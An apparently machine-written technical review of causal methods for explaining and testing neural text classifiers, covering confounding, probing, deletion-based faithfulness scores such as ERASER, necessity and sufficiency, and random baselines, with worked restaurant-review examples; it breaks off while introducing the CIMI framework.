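# Causality-inspired methods for faithful explanations of neural text models, and the intervention tests that check them

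## What a faithful explanation is, and why interventions are needed to test one

Explanation methods for neural text models aim to find out why a model gave a particular output for a particular text. The models compute their outputs using millions or billions of numbers set in training, and a person learns almost nothing by reading them. An explainer is a method or trained network that produces a shorter explanation, such as a few highlighted words or a sentence. The explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what the model's output depends on. Dependence is a matter of cause and effect, so research that took shape around 2019 to 2021 uses causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with causes, to build and check explainers. The basic tool is the intervention, which means setting one thing to a chosen value, keeping the rest as it was, and seeing whether the output changes.

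### One review, three explanations

Consider a classifier that reads a restaurant review and predicts the diner's overall rating, from one to five stars. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022), a benchmark built on this task, includes the toy review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Suppose the classifier gives it four stars.

An explanation could highlight words, such as "Excellent lobster". It could score concepts, which are properties that the wording as a whole expresses (food +2 stars, service 0, decor 0). Or it could be written in ordinary sentences, as when a language model explains its own answer. Written explanations have spread quickly. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, found them in nearly half of the papers on explaining text models from outside language-processing research.

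If the classifier gives four stars to every review that praises the food and two stars to all others, then highlighting "Excellent lobster" is a faithful explanation. Most diners would also accept the explanation "The lobster and the decor earned four stars, and the rude waiter prevented a fifth." But it is false of this classifier, which would still have given four stars if the review had praised the waiter and criticized the decor.

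Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the prediction. The sentence about the waiter is plausible without being faithful. If a classifier had learned to mark down any review containing "but", an explanation that highlighted that word would be faithful but would look like a software fault. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give an extreme example of each case. A printout of all the model's weights is perfectly faithful but convinces nobody. The reasons a person would give for the same decision are perfectly plausible, even though they have nothing to do with the model.

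The harmful explanations are those that are plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong account of how the program made that prediction.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test faithfulness, because if they knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Comparing highlights with those of human annotators also fails, because it rewards the explainer for highlighting the words a person would choose, even when the model relied on other words and got the answer wrong. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, even though it would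 tell them nothing true about the model's reasoning.

The same paper argues against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Because an explanation simplifies the model, it will always fail on some input, so it is more sensible to ask how faithful it is and on which inputs. Lyu and colleagues find no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, and researchers tend to define it by whichever test they run. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, recast it as the accurate attribution of causality to the model, which suggests using tests that check causal claims.

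### Causes, confounders and a small calculation

A causal graph is a drawing in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. For the reviews, Abraham and colleagues draw arrows from the diner's situation to four concepts (food, service, ambiance, noise), from the situation and the concepts to the text, and from the text to the classifier's output. A structural causal model adds an equation for each step. Slightly simplified from Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, the equations are:

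- concepts: (C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(ε₁)
- text: X = g(C₁, …, Cₖ, ε₂)
- output: Y = f(X)

The ε terms are independent random quantities that stand for everything the graph leaves out, such as the diner's vocabulary. The function f is the classifier, and it is the only one of the three functions we can run.

The do-operator denotes an intervention. If S stands for praise of the service, do(S = 1) replaces the equation that normally determines S with S = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. So E[Y | S = 1] is the average output over reviews that happen to praise the service, and E[Y | do(S = 1)] is the average output if every review had to praise it. The two averages differ when there is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together though neither causes the other. Good management is an example, because it leads a restaurant to hire both good cooks and good waiters.

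Here are 100 invented reviews from such a world, scored by the food-only classifier.

| Praises food | Praises service | Number of reviews | Classifier's stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 40 | 4 |
| yes | no | 10 | 4 |
| no | yes | 10 | 2 |
| no | no | 40 | 2 |

A correlational explainer compares averages. Reviews that praise the service average (40 × 4 + 10 × 2) / 50 = 3.6 stars, and the others average (10 × 4 + 40 × 2) / 50 = 2.4 stars, so the explainer attributes the difference of 1.2 stars to service. Abraham and colleagues include this subtraction among the methods they evaluate. An intervention rewrites all 100 reviews to praise the service, leaving the food unchanged. Fifty still get four stars and fifty get two, for an average of 3.0. Rewriting all 100 so that none praises the service also gives 3.0. The effect of service is therefore zero, and the effect of food, found the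 same way, is two stars.

More data would not help, because a million reviews in the same proportions would give the same 1.2. Adjusting for praise of the food would help. If we compare reviews with and without praise for the service separately among those that praise the food and those that do not, the difference disappears in both groups. But adjustment works only if someone has thought of the confounding concept and labelled it, and if the two middle rows of the table contain reviews.

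Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example with two binary features that are always equal, so the data contain no rows where they differ. Each value occurs half the time, and the model outputs the first feature. They computed Shapley values, which credit each feature with the average change in expected output when it is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features. Suppose both features are 1. If the expected output is conditioned on observed data, revealing the second feature first raises it from 1/2 to 1, because the first feature must have the same value. Revealing it last changes nothing. The second feature therefore gets a credit of 1/4, the same as the first, even though the model ignores it. If features are instead set by intervention, the second feature gets zero credit.

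*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the conditional version as the natural measure of predictive importance, and someone who wants to guess the stars from the service alone is right to value the service. Another argument for the conditional version is that the interventional one has to run the model on combinations that never occur in the data, where it may behave oddly. For faithfulness, though, Janzing and colleagues seem to have the better argument, because what an observer can infer from a feature depends on the data, and an explanation of the model should not change when the data's correlations do.

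Correlational scores can also put concepts in the wrong order. If the classifier took off half a star for complaints about noise, and these complaints were spread evenly across the table, the subtraction would still rank service (1.2) above noise (0.5). Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) proved a general result of this sort in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*. For any process that generates texts, there is a slightly modified process with an added hidden confounder, and a model, for which a score computed only from observed data ranks two concept changes wrongly. The theorem does not establish how often such cases occur in practice.

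A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. If a careless waiter lets the lobster go cold, service affects the food and, through it, the star rating. Service then has a total effect on the food-only classifier, measured by letting the food change with the service, but no direct effect, measured by holding the food fixed. Both measurements are correct, so an explainer's output must be labeled as a direct or total effect.

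Effects can also be average or individual. If a classifier adds a star for friendly service in short reviews and removes one in long reviews, the average effect can be near zero even though the rating of every review changes. For concepts, the average effect is called the causal concept effect (CaCE) and the effect on a single text is called the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE).

Measuring the individual effect requires a counterfactual, which is the review the same diner would have written about the same meal if the waiter had been friendly. This is stricter than do(S = 1), which only requires a population of reviews with service set to good.

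### Information that a model holds but does not use

Another way to study a model is to examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from text to output. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the text from these activations. If a probe can predict the quality of the service from the restaurant classifier's activations, the information is present, but this doesn't show that the classifier uses it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the information can be left over from earlier processing, and later computation may never access it.

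In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did about equally well on models trained with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started from. In a separate run with random starting vectors, probe accuracy was only 60 to 63%.

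To find out whether a model uses some information, one can remove that information and run the model again. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, erased the direction it relied on from the activations, and repeated this with fresh probes until none did better than always guessing the most common label. Probes could identify the start and end of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, but erasing either property barely changed word-prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% and 94.3% after). Erasing fine-grained parts of speech, which probes identified with 90% accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Erasing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%, so more than half of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech information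 and the rest from removing that many directions.

Those numbers come from a setting in which BERT sees the word it has to predict. When the word was hidden, erasing phrase boundaries lowered prediction accuracy by about one point. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance across the six properties in the first setting, though a moderate correlation would be hard to detect with only six data points.

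In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, when the model is prompted to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split the activations into thousands of simpler features and made two lists, one of the features with the most weight in the probe and one of the features to which the model's answer was most sensitive. The lists shared only 11 to 14% of their entries. Removing 16 features on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features found only on the probe's list and 1% for 16 random features.

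The shared features had an advantage because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the answer, and on held-out data the gap was narrower (12% against 8.5%). The 6% figure is well above the random rate, so a probe does give a weak indication of what a model uses.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, replacing some internal states changed the predicted count even though probes could barely read the count from those states.

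### What causes the output and what causes the outcome

Explaining why the classifier gave a review four stars is different from explaining why the diner did. Abraham and colleagues use the same edited reviews to measure both the change in the model's output and the change in the ratings that human readers assign. A faithful explanation of the food-only classifier would show that service has no effect on its output, but it would be a mistake to conclude that service doesn't matter to diners.

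Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when an effect on the model does carry over to the world. Their measure switches one yes/no feature from 0 to 1, keeps all other features as they are, and averages the change in the model's predicted probability over a dataset. A model of drownings may well respond to ice cream sales in this way, and ice cream drowns nobody. Their main theorem gives conditions under which a feature has a non-zero effect on the model exactly when it is a direct cause of the real outcome:

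- The statistical dependences in the data match the causal graph that generated them.
- The model reproduces the probability of the outcome given the features exactly.
- The data leave out no relevant variable.
- No feature is itself an effect of the outcome.

Restaurant reviews violate most of these conditions. The food-only classifier ignores service, which presumably matters to diners, so it does not reproduce the real probabilities. When a review ends with "never coming back", the phrase is an effect of the diner's verdict, so a classifier that responded strongly to it would predict the verdict well but give a misleading picture of its causes.

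The theory is weaker when some causes are missing from the data. If a missing direct cause has a recorded stand-in, the stand-in shows an effect on the model, and Cheng and colleagues accept it as a substitute. That may be enough for judging whether the model is sensible, but not for deciding how to act. For example, if ice cream sales stand in for hot weather, banning ice cream would not prevent drownings. Features that are neither causes nor stand-ins can also show an effect, and checking whether they are statistically independent of the outcome identifies only some of them. If a direct cause is missing and has no recorded stand-in, the causal interpretation is no longer valid.

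In simulations with known graphs, more than 90% of the true direct causes had an effect on the model when all variables were present. With six direct causes missing and no stand-ins, the figure was around 70%. This score appears to count only the true causes found, so it would not reflect variables wrongly identified as causes.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model cannot establish how the world is structured. The two papers are compatible despite appearing opposed. The conditions about missing variables and the direction of cause are claims about the world that no test of the model can verify, and Oh and Jin argue that such premises must come from outside the model.

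### Why a text is hard to change cleanly

The narrower question about the model seems easier to test, because an experimenter can rerun the classifier with a changed input but can't replay a dinner with a different waiter. If the input were a table with a column for service, an intervention would mean changing one cell.

A review has no separate column for service that can be changed on its own. In "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", deleting "rude waiter" leaves a sentence that breaks off after "but". The classifier may have seen nothing like that in training, and Lyu and colleagues point out that its confidence can then drop because the input is strange, whatever the deleted words contributed. Replacing only "rude" with "friendly" leaves a "but" that no longer makes sense. The edited version in Abraham and colleagues' example changes the conjunction too, and reads "Excellent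 lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". That is the right edit for the concept of service, since a diner with a friendly waiter would have had no reason to write "but". However, a classifier that reacts only to "but" will then show an effect of service. Changing a word and changing a concept are different interventions, and they can give different answers about the same model.

A concept can also affect many parts of a text. Feder and colleagues give the example of news articles about politicians, where a classifier could probably still tell who an article is about after the name was removed. Replacing the name with another politician's doesn't solve the problem, because the topics and adjectives would have been different too. The experimenter needs a new article that is identical in everything that does not depend on the politician. People can write such texts, but this is slow and expensive.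 In 2021 Feder and colleagues judged automatic generation too hard in most cases, so they altered the model's internal representation of the text instead. In 2023 Gat and colleagues instructed a large language model to rewrite the texts while holding the confounding concepts fixed.

None of these methods produces the true counterfactual. Gat and colleagues note that this would require complete knowledge of the process that produced the original text, including details about its writer. We can measure the classifier's response to a rewritten review exactly, but the rewritten review is only a best guess at what the diner would have written.

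## Testing highlighted words by deleting or replacing them

Because it is hard to change a concept in a text without changing anything else, researchers often settle for a cruder intervention. They delete the words that an explainer highlighted, or all the other words, and run the explained model again.

### Two deletion scores

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark built around this test. It combines seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. The datasets include movie reviews, factual claims to check against a source (FEVER), and sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other (e-SNLI). A passage highlighted as the reason for a prediction is called a rationale, whether a person or an explainer chose it.

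Write x for the full text, r for the rationale and x \ r for the text without it. Let m be the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicted from the full text. The two scores are:

- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose the probability is 0.90 on the full text, 0.40 without the highlighted words and 0.85 on those words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good, but so is low sufficiency, despite the name, because it means the highlighted words alone recover nearly all of the model's confidence. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident with the highlighted words alone than with the full text.

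Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree. Suppose a review praises the lobster in its opening line and the soup in its last, and an explainer highlights only "excellent lobster" for the food-only classifier. Deleting those words changes little because the soup remains, so comprehensiveness is near zero, which is a poor result. But the words are enough on their own to support the prediction, so sufficiency is also near zero, which is a good result. The reverse can happen when an explainer highlights only "not" in "not bad", since deleting "not" can flip the prediction but "not" alone doesn't support any prediction.

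An explainer could do well on both scores by highlighting everything, so a fair comparison needs rationales of equal length. For explainers that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. To measure sufficiency, they kept only those words each time and again averaged the results.

On movie reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for randomly ordered words. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many partly deleted copies of the text. Attention weights are the weights with which a model combines information from different words. On FEVER, attention weights had almost the same comprehensiveness as random ordering (0.037 against 0.034) and identical sufficiency. But attention weights matched the human highlights on movie reviews better than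 LIME did, which fits the earlier distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. LIME's scores call for some caution because it builds its explanations by deleting words, so a deletion test suits it.

### Necessity and sufficiency with replacement words

Deletion compares a text with only one alternative, the same text with some words removed. A rationale that is sufficient when the other words are missing may not be sufficient when they are different. For example, a model that predicts four stars from "Excellent lobster" alone may not do so from "We had been promised excellent lobster".

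Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, illustrates a related distinction with a bank that grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit, so an applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and gets the loan. If the applicant is told that this income and deposit are sufficient, and then spends 20,000 of the savings, the bank refuses the loan. The two facts were sufficient only if nobody interfered with anything else. A stricter definition of sufficiency requires the outcome to hold whatever values the other variables take.

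Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, chose something between these extremes and averaged over plausible alternatives. They studied classifiers that flag hate speech. For a word w and a prediction y, their definitions are:

- necessity = the probability that replacing w changes the prediction, among similar texts that contain w and get prediction y
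- sufficiency = the probability that putting w in produces prediction y, among similar texts that lack w and get a different prediction

High values now mean more of both, unlike in ERASER. (Other researchers combine the two into one probability and use it as a training target.)

In practice, Balkır and colleagues estimated simpler versions. For necessity, they blanked out random sets of words that always included w, had a language model fill the gaps, and measured how often the prediction changed. For sufficiency, they blanked out random sets that never included w and measured how often the prediction stayed the same. They generated about 100 rewritten texts per word for each score. The necessity score gave more weight to texts with fewer changed words, because a change in the prediction is then easier to attribute to one word.

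The language model that filled the gaps was GPT-2, trained further on about 130,000 inoffensive comments. An ordinary model filling gaps in an originally abusive sentence about women might write more abuse. The classifier would then flag the new words, and the test would wrongly attribute the result to "women".

Their example is "I hate women". For a good classifier, the word "women" is necessary for the hate speech label, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. The word should not be sufficient, because many harmless sentences mention women. A single importance score cannot express both that a word is necessary and that it is not sufficient.

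The difference was large in real classifiers. Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers, computed the scores on openly hateful sentences, and counted how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same group. Four of the results are below. Each classifier is named after the labelled tweet dataset it was trained on.

| Classifier | Word | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless mentions flagged |
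|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate speech | women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta, hate speech | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, any abuse | Muslims | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, any abuse | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |

SHAP, a popular tool that estimates Shapley values, gave "Muslims" almost the same importance in the two abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), although one flagged harmless mentions more than three times as often as the other. Sufficiency did distinguish the two classifiers. This is better evidence than a deletion score alone, because the scores from one set of sentences predicted errors on another. However, the evidence comes from only two words and from sentences built from templates.

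### The objection from unnatural inputs

Text with words deleted is unlike the text the model was trained on, so some of the drop from 0.90 to 0.40 may reflect damage to the text rather than the loss of evidence.

Work on images shows most clearly how large the damage can be. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, blotted out a random 90% of the pixels in a large collection of photographs. A trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, but the original classifier couldn't handle the damaged photographs.

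Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found this argument incomplete. They pointed out that, for a particular trained model, removing the words undoubtedly caused the drop. Training on texts with gaps might have changed the response, but it would also have produced a different model.

Their own objection is that the model's response to an altered text may not reflect what it learned from data, as readers expect an explanation to do. Imagine a classifier trained to judge single words as positive or negative. To test an explanation of its verdict on "gorgeous", we replace the word with BERT's mask symbol, a placeholder for a hidden word. The score now depends on the classifier's output for a lone mask symbol, which never occurred in its training. That output depends largely on arbitrary factors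 such as the random numbers used to start training, so the explanation could score differently on two classifiers that had learned exactly the same thing about "gorgeous".

Hase and colleagues also trained models on masked text so that deletion would be a fairer test. With the same search procedure, comprehensiveness was up to 24 points lower on these models (on a scale of 100), and sufficiency was 17 points worse on one dataset. They attribute the difference to ordinary models not being trained on text with gaps, which makes it easy to find deletions that push their confidence to an extreme. This is probably part of the reason, but training on masked text also teaches a model to predict from fewer words, which would lower comprehensiveness by itself.

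### Retraining and plausible replacements

Hooker and colleagues answered the objection by retraining the classifier. In their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), an explainer ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The experimenter replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new classifier from scratch, and measures how far its accuracy falls. A better explainer should cause a larger fall. Several standard explainers did no better than a random choice of pixels.

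ROAR removes the mismatch between training and test data, but the retrained classifier is not the model being explained. If two features carry the same information and the explained model uses only one, deleting that one doesn't lower the new classifier's accuracy, because the new classifier can learn to use the other, and so a correct explanation looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended deleting progressively more features, so that a sharp fall in accuracy eventually reveals the redundant group.

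Another weakness of ROAR, noted in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), is that the retrained classifier can use the positions of the missing pixels as cues. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR, which researchers still use widely, is persistently biased towards blurry explanations. ROAR also needs explanations for a whole dataset and cannot judge a single one. It was an important demonstration of the problem, but it seems a poor way to find out what a given text model depends on.

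The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and replace the deleted words with something more natural. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random words from texts, using the model's remaining accuracy as a sign of how similar the altered texts were to those it was trained on. The best methods were replacing the words with the mask symbol and stopping the model from attending to them. Averaging over replacements proposed by BERT was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

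That is surprising, since BERT's replacements should read more naturally than a row of mask symbols. One likely reason is that accuracy depends on more than how natural the text is. If "dull" replaces "gorgeous", the new sentence reads normally and the classifier is right to change its answer, but the experimenter counts the change as an error.

Balkır and colleagues found a different problem with BERT, which predicts the hidden word correctly about half the time. The text therefore often stays the same, and predictable words look unimportant even if the classifier relies on them. Their GPT-2 filler gave more varied replacements, but the quality dropped as the number of gaps grew.

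They also repeated their experiment with mask symbols. The necessity of "women" for the Founta hate-speech classifier fell from 0.82 to 0.53, while its sufficiency hardly changed (0.29 and 0.30). The broad differences between classifiers remained, so how words are removed may matter less for comparing models than for judging whether a single score is high.

### Comparison with randomly chosen words

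Deleting any words can damage a text, so an explainer's highlights should do better than a random selection of the same size. DeYoung et al. and Hooker et al. both reported random baselines, but only as averages over a dataset.

Hase and colleagues compared LIME with a stronger baseline, a random search that tries many selections of words for each text and keeps the one with the best score. With the same computing budget, the search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. LIME's words weren't necessarily worse than a typical random choice, since the search kept only its best selection. Some of the selections it found may also be odd inputs that happen to make the model confident.

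Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, made the random comparison into a statistical test for each text. They keep the 20% of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the explainer ranks highest and either delete the rest or replace it with tokens drawn from other texts in the dataset. From the replacements they filter out tokens that obviously indicate a label. They then calculate how much of the prediction survives:

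retention = (score on the changed text − score on an empty text) / (score on the original − score on an empty text)

In one illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. The test is repeated with 50 random selections of the same size. If the explainer's words have higher retention than 46 of the 50, the win rate is 92%. When the other words are replaced with random tokens instead of deleted, the same highlighted words get a score of 0.61, a retention of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

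The main experiment covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, small by the standards of 2026. It used 500 texts from each of four English datasets: SST-2 (short movie-review snippets), IMDB (long movie reviews), e-SNLI and AG News (news topics). The two explainers were attention weights and gradients. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each token. In total, there were 56 combinations of model, dataset and explainer.

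With deletion, 18 of the 56 had a win rate below 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty call "anti-faithful". Fourteen of these involved gradients. In several snippets full of adjectives like "gorgeous" and "witty", the gradient method ranked "a" first and lost to every random selection.

An explainer that can't clearly beat random words is not much use, but "worse than random" is too strong for many of these cases. Half of the 18 win rates lie between 45 and 50%, and the published margins of error for other settings are about ±2 to 6 points. Ties also count as losses, so even a random explainer would score slightly under 50%. Fewer cases are clear failures, such as the 29.5% win rate for gradients with GPT-2 on e-SNLI.

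The choice between deletion and replacement also changed the results. These are the win rates for attention on the short and the long movie reviews.

| Model | Short, deletion | Short, replacement | Long, deletion | Long, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 | 44.0 | 38.3 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 75.3 |
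| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 | 59.6 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| Mistral | 57.5 | 56.1 | 83.8 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 80.5 |

On short reviews, deletion gave the higher figure for six of the seven models. On long reviews, replacement gave the higher figure for four of the seven, with gaps of more than 20 points for both Llama models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that this is because deleting four-fifths of a long review badly degrades the text, while replacement preserves its length. Their explanation is plausible, but four models out of seven show a tendency at most. Across all three short-text datasets, deletion was higher in two-thirds of cases, usually by very little.

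Deletion and replacement disagreed most strikingly for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement, while gradients had about 83% with both. A researcher would have slightly preferred attention after testing only with deletion, but rejected it after testing only with replacement. In 5 of the 28 attention settings, the choice of test determined whether the win rate passed the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence. They recommend reporting both results and treating a gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation. Results also varied widely in six other languages, and rewording the prompt for GPT-2 raised attention's win rate on SST-2 from 43% to 73%.

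They also checked whether highlights that resemble human ones are more faithful. For three models on e-SNLI, they correlated each text's win rate with the overlap between the words the explainer highlighted and the words people had marked. All the correlations were below 0.04 in absolute value. With roughly 350 to 490 texts per test, a correlation of 0.14 or more would probably have been detected, so any relationship on this dataset is weak. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against using human highlights to judge faithfulness.

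Explainers do better in other recent tests. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), word rankings for a language model's next token beat random rankings on 91% of targets when the test removed words in order of importance, and on 78% when it added them back in that order. These tests measure the effect across the whole ranking instead of at a single 20% cut-off, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with the win rates above.

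Two explainers that rank the same words in the same order can still get different test scores. Some tests keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score, to avoid a hard cut-off. Suppose one explainer gives three words the importance scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them exactly half as much. The test keeps 1.8 words on average for the first and 0.9 for the second. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) corrects this by raising all of an explainer's scores to a power, chosen so that the test keeps the same expected number of words for every explainer. After the correction, no explainer was consistently best at sufficiency.

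### Using the sufficiency score in training

If a low sufficiency score identifies words that carry most of the evidence, training a classifier to attend to those words should help it. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested this with human-marked rationales from six datasets and four small language models. They trained one version of each model normally and another with a penalty whenever its attention departed from the human rationale.

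The penalty improved average performance in only 6 to 8 of 14 task versions, depending on the model. The best case was BERT on recognizing arguments about unfamiliar topics, where performance rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar ones. Across datasets, Kamp and colleagues found no reliable link between the sufficiency score and the benefit. The closest they came was a correlation of −0.49 for BERT, which could easily be due to chance with six data points.

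For individual texts, Kamp and colleagues found the opposite of what they expected. In most comparisons, models were right more often on the texts with the highest scores, whose rationales were least sufficient, than on those with the lowest. They concluded that the score reflects how the rest of the text interacts with the rationale, and proposed renaming it "contextual impact". In one of their examples, the model's prediction was more positive for "the greatest family-oriented" alone than for the full sentence, because the other words lowered it.

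Some of this pattern follows from how the score is calculated. The score is the probability of the correct label on the full text minus its probability on the rationale alone. A score of 0.8 is possible only if the model gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.8 on the full text, and a score of −0.8 only if it gave that label at most 0.2. The highest scores will therefore tend to belong to correct predictions, whatever the rationales are like.

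Their practical conclusion still holds despite this, because it also rests on the finding that the score was not linked to how much training helped. The score is therefore a poor guide to which words a classifier should learn from. But the rationales came from people, and the training changed the classifier, so this result doesn't settle whether a deletion score can train an explainer for a classifier that stays fixed.

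## Explainers trained with causal losses

An explainer for a fixed classifier can itself be a neural network. Researchers run many interventions during training and adjust the explainer to reduce the loss, a number that measures how poorly its explanations fit the results. The trained explainer can then explain new texts without testing each one from scratch. One example in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is CXPlain, which trains explanation models with a causal objective and also estimates how uncertain their explanations are.

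A loss rewards an explainer only for fitting the interventions included in that loss. If the explainer is trained only on word deletions, its explanations may not hold when someone rewrites the text or changes the model's internal state.

### Importance scores as treatment effects

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Causality Inspired Framework for Model Interpretation*, found that the importance scores from some representative explanation methods already match a causal measure, the average treatment effect. In medicine, this is the average difference a drug makes to patients' outcomes. Here the treatment is the presence of a word or phrase, and the outcome is the model's output.

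The size of the effect depends on what happens to the other words. For example, a classifier might give four stars to any review that praises the lobster or the soup, and two stars to the rest. Given a review that praises both, we want to know how much the praise for the lobster matters.

| Praise for the soup | Stars with lobster praise | Stars without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | 4 | 4 | 0 |
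| kept or deleted by coin flip | 4 | 3 on average | 1 |
| deleted | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Deleting only the lobster phrase gives the effect in the top row. A simplified version of LIME that weights all the altered copies equally gives the effect in the middle row. The Shapley value is also 1, because it averages over the two orders in which the phrases can be added, and the lobster phrase adds two stars when it comes first and none when it comes second. All three effects are correct, but they are effects of different interventions.

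Random deletion works like a randomized trial. The coin flips break any link between praise for the lobster and praise for the soup, so these scores avoid the confounding that misled the explainer based on comparing averages. Wu and colleagues point to two other challenges, which are finding causes that generalize across texts and giving a causally complete explanation of each prediction. Deleting one phrase at a time gives an incomplete explanation here, because both dishes get a score of zero and the four stars are left unexplained.

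*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several causal interpretations of scores that published applied papers have made without adequate support. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. The table shows how this kind of interpretation can fail, since the lobster phrase has a Shapley value of one star, yet deleting it from this review doesn't change the prediction. The paper also rejects saying that a feature "caused the prediction", because it holds that attribution methods compute only associations. That objection is right for claims about effects on the world, but it seems too sweeping for methods that set the inputs themselves and rerun the model.

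Attribution gets more complicated when features cause one another. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) compares attribution scores with known causal effects in synthetic data generated from causal equations the researchers wrote. The explained model was a lasso, a type of linear regression that sets many weights to zero. The scores were meant to match total rather than direct effects, so a waiter who lets the lobster go cold would get some credit even if the classifier used only the food. Only the causal methods shifted credit towards root features, which influence others but have no causes in the data.

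The new method matched the true effects best. However, the researchers gave both it and a causal version of Shapley values the true causal equations, and nobody has such equations for restaurant reviews.

A treatment effect on the output also doesn't explain what happens inside the model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work on explaining models' internal workings, treats LIME as a causal method because feeding a model a chosen input is an intervention. But the simple model that LIME fits has no connection to the internal causes of the original model's behaviour. LIME will give the same explanation for two classifiers that respond identically to every altered copy of a review, even if they compute their answers differently.

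### CIMI's three modules

Wu and colleagues built the Causality-Inspired Model Interpreter (CIMI) to meet the two challenges they identified. Its causal sufficiency module requires the explanation alone to preserve the prediction, which guards against explanations that leave out too much, such as the zero scores for both dishes.

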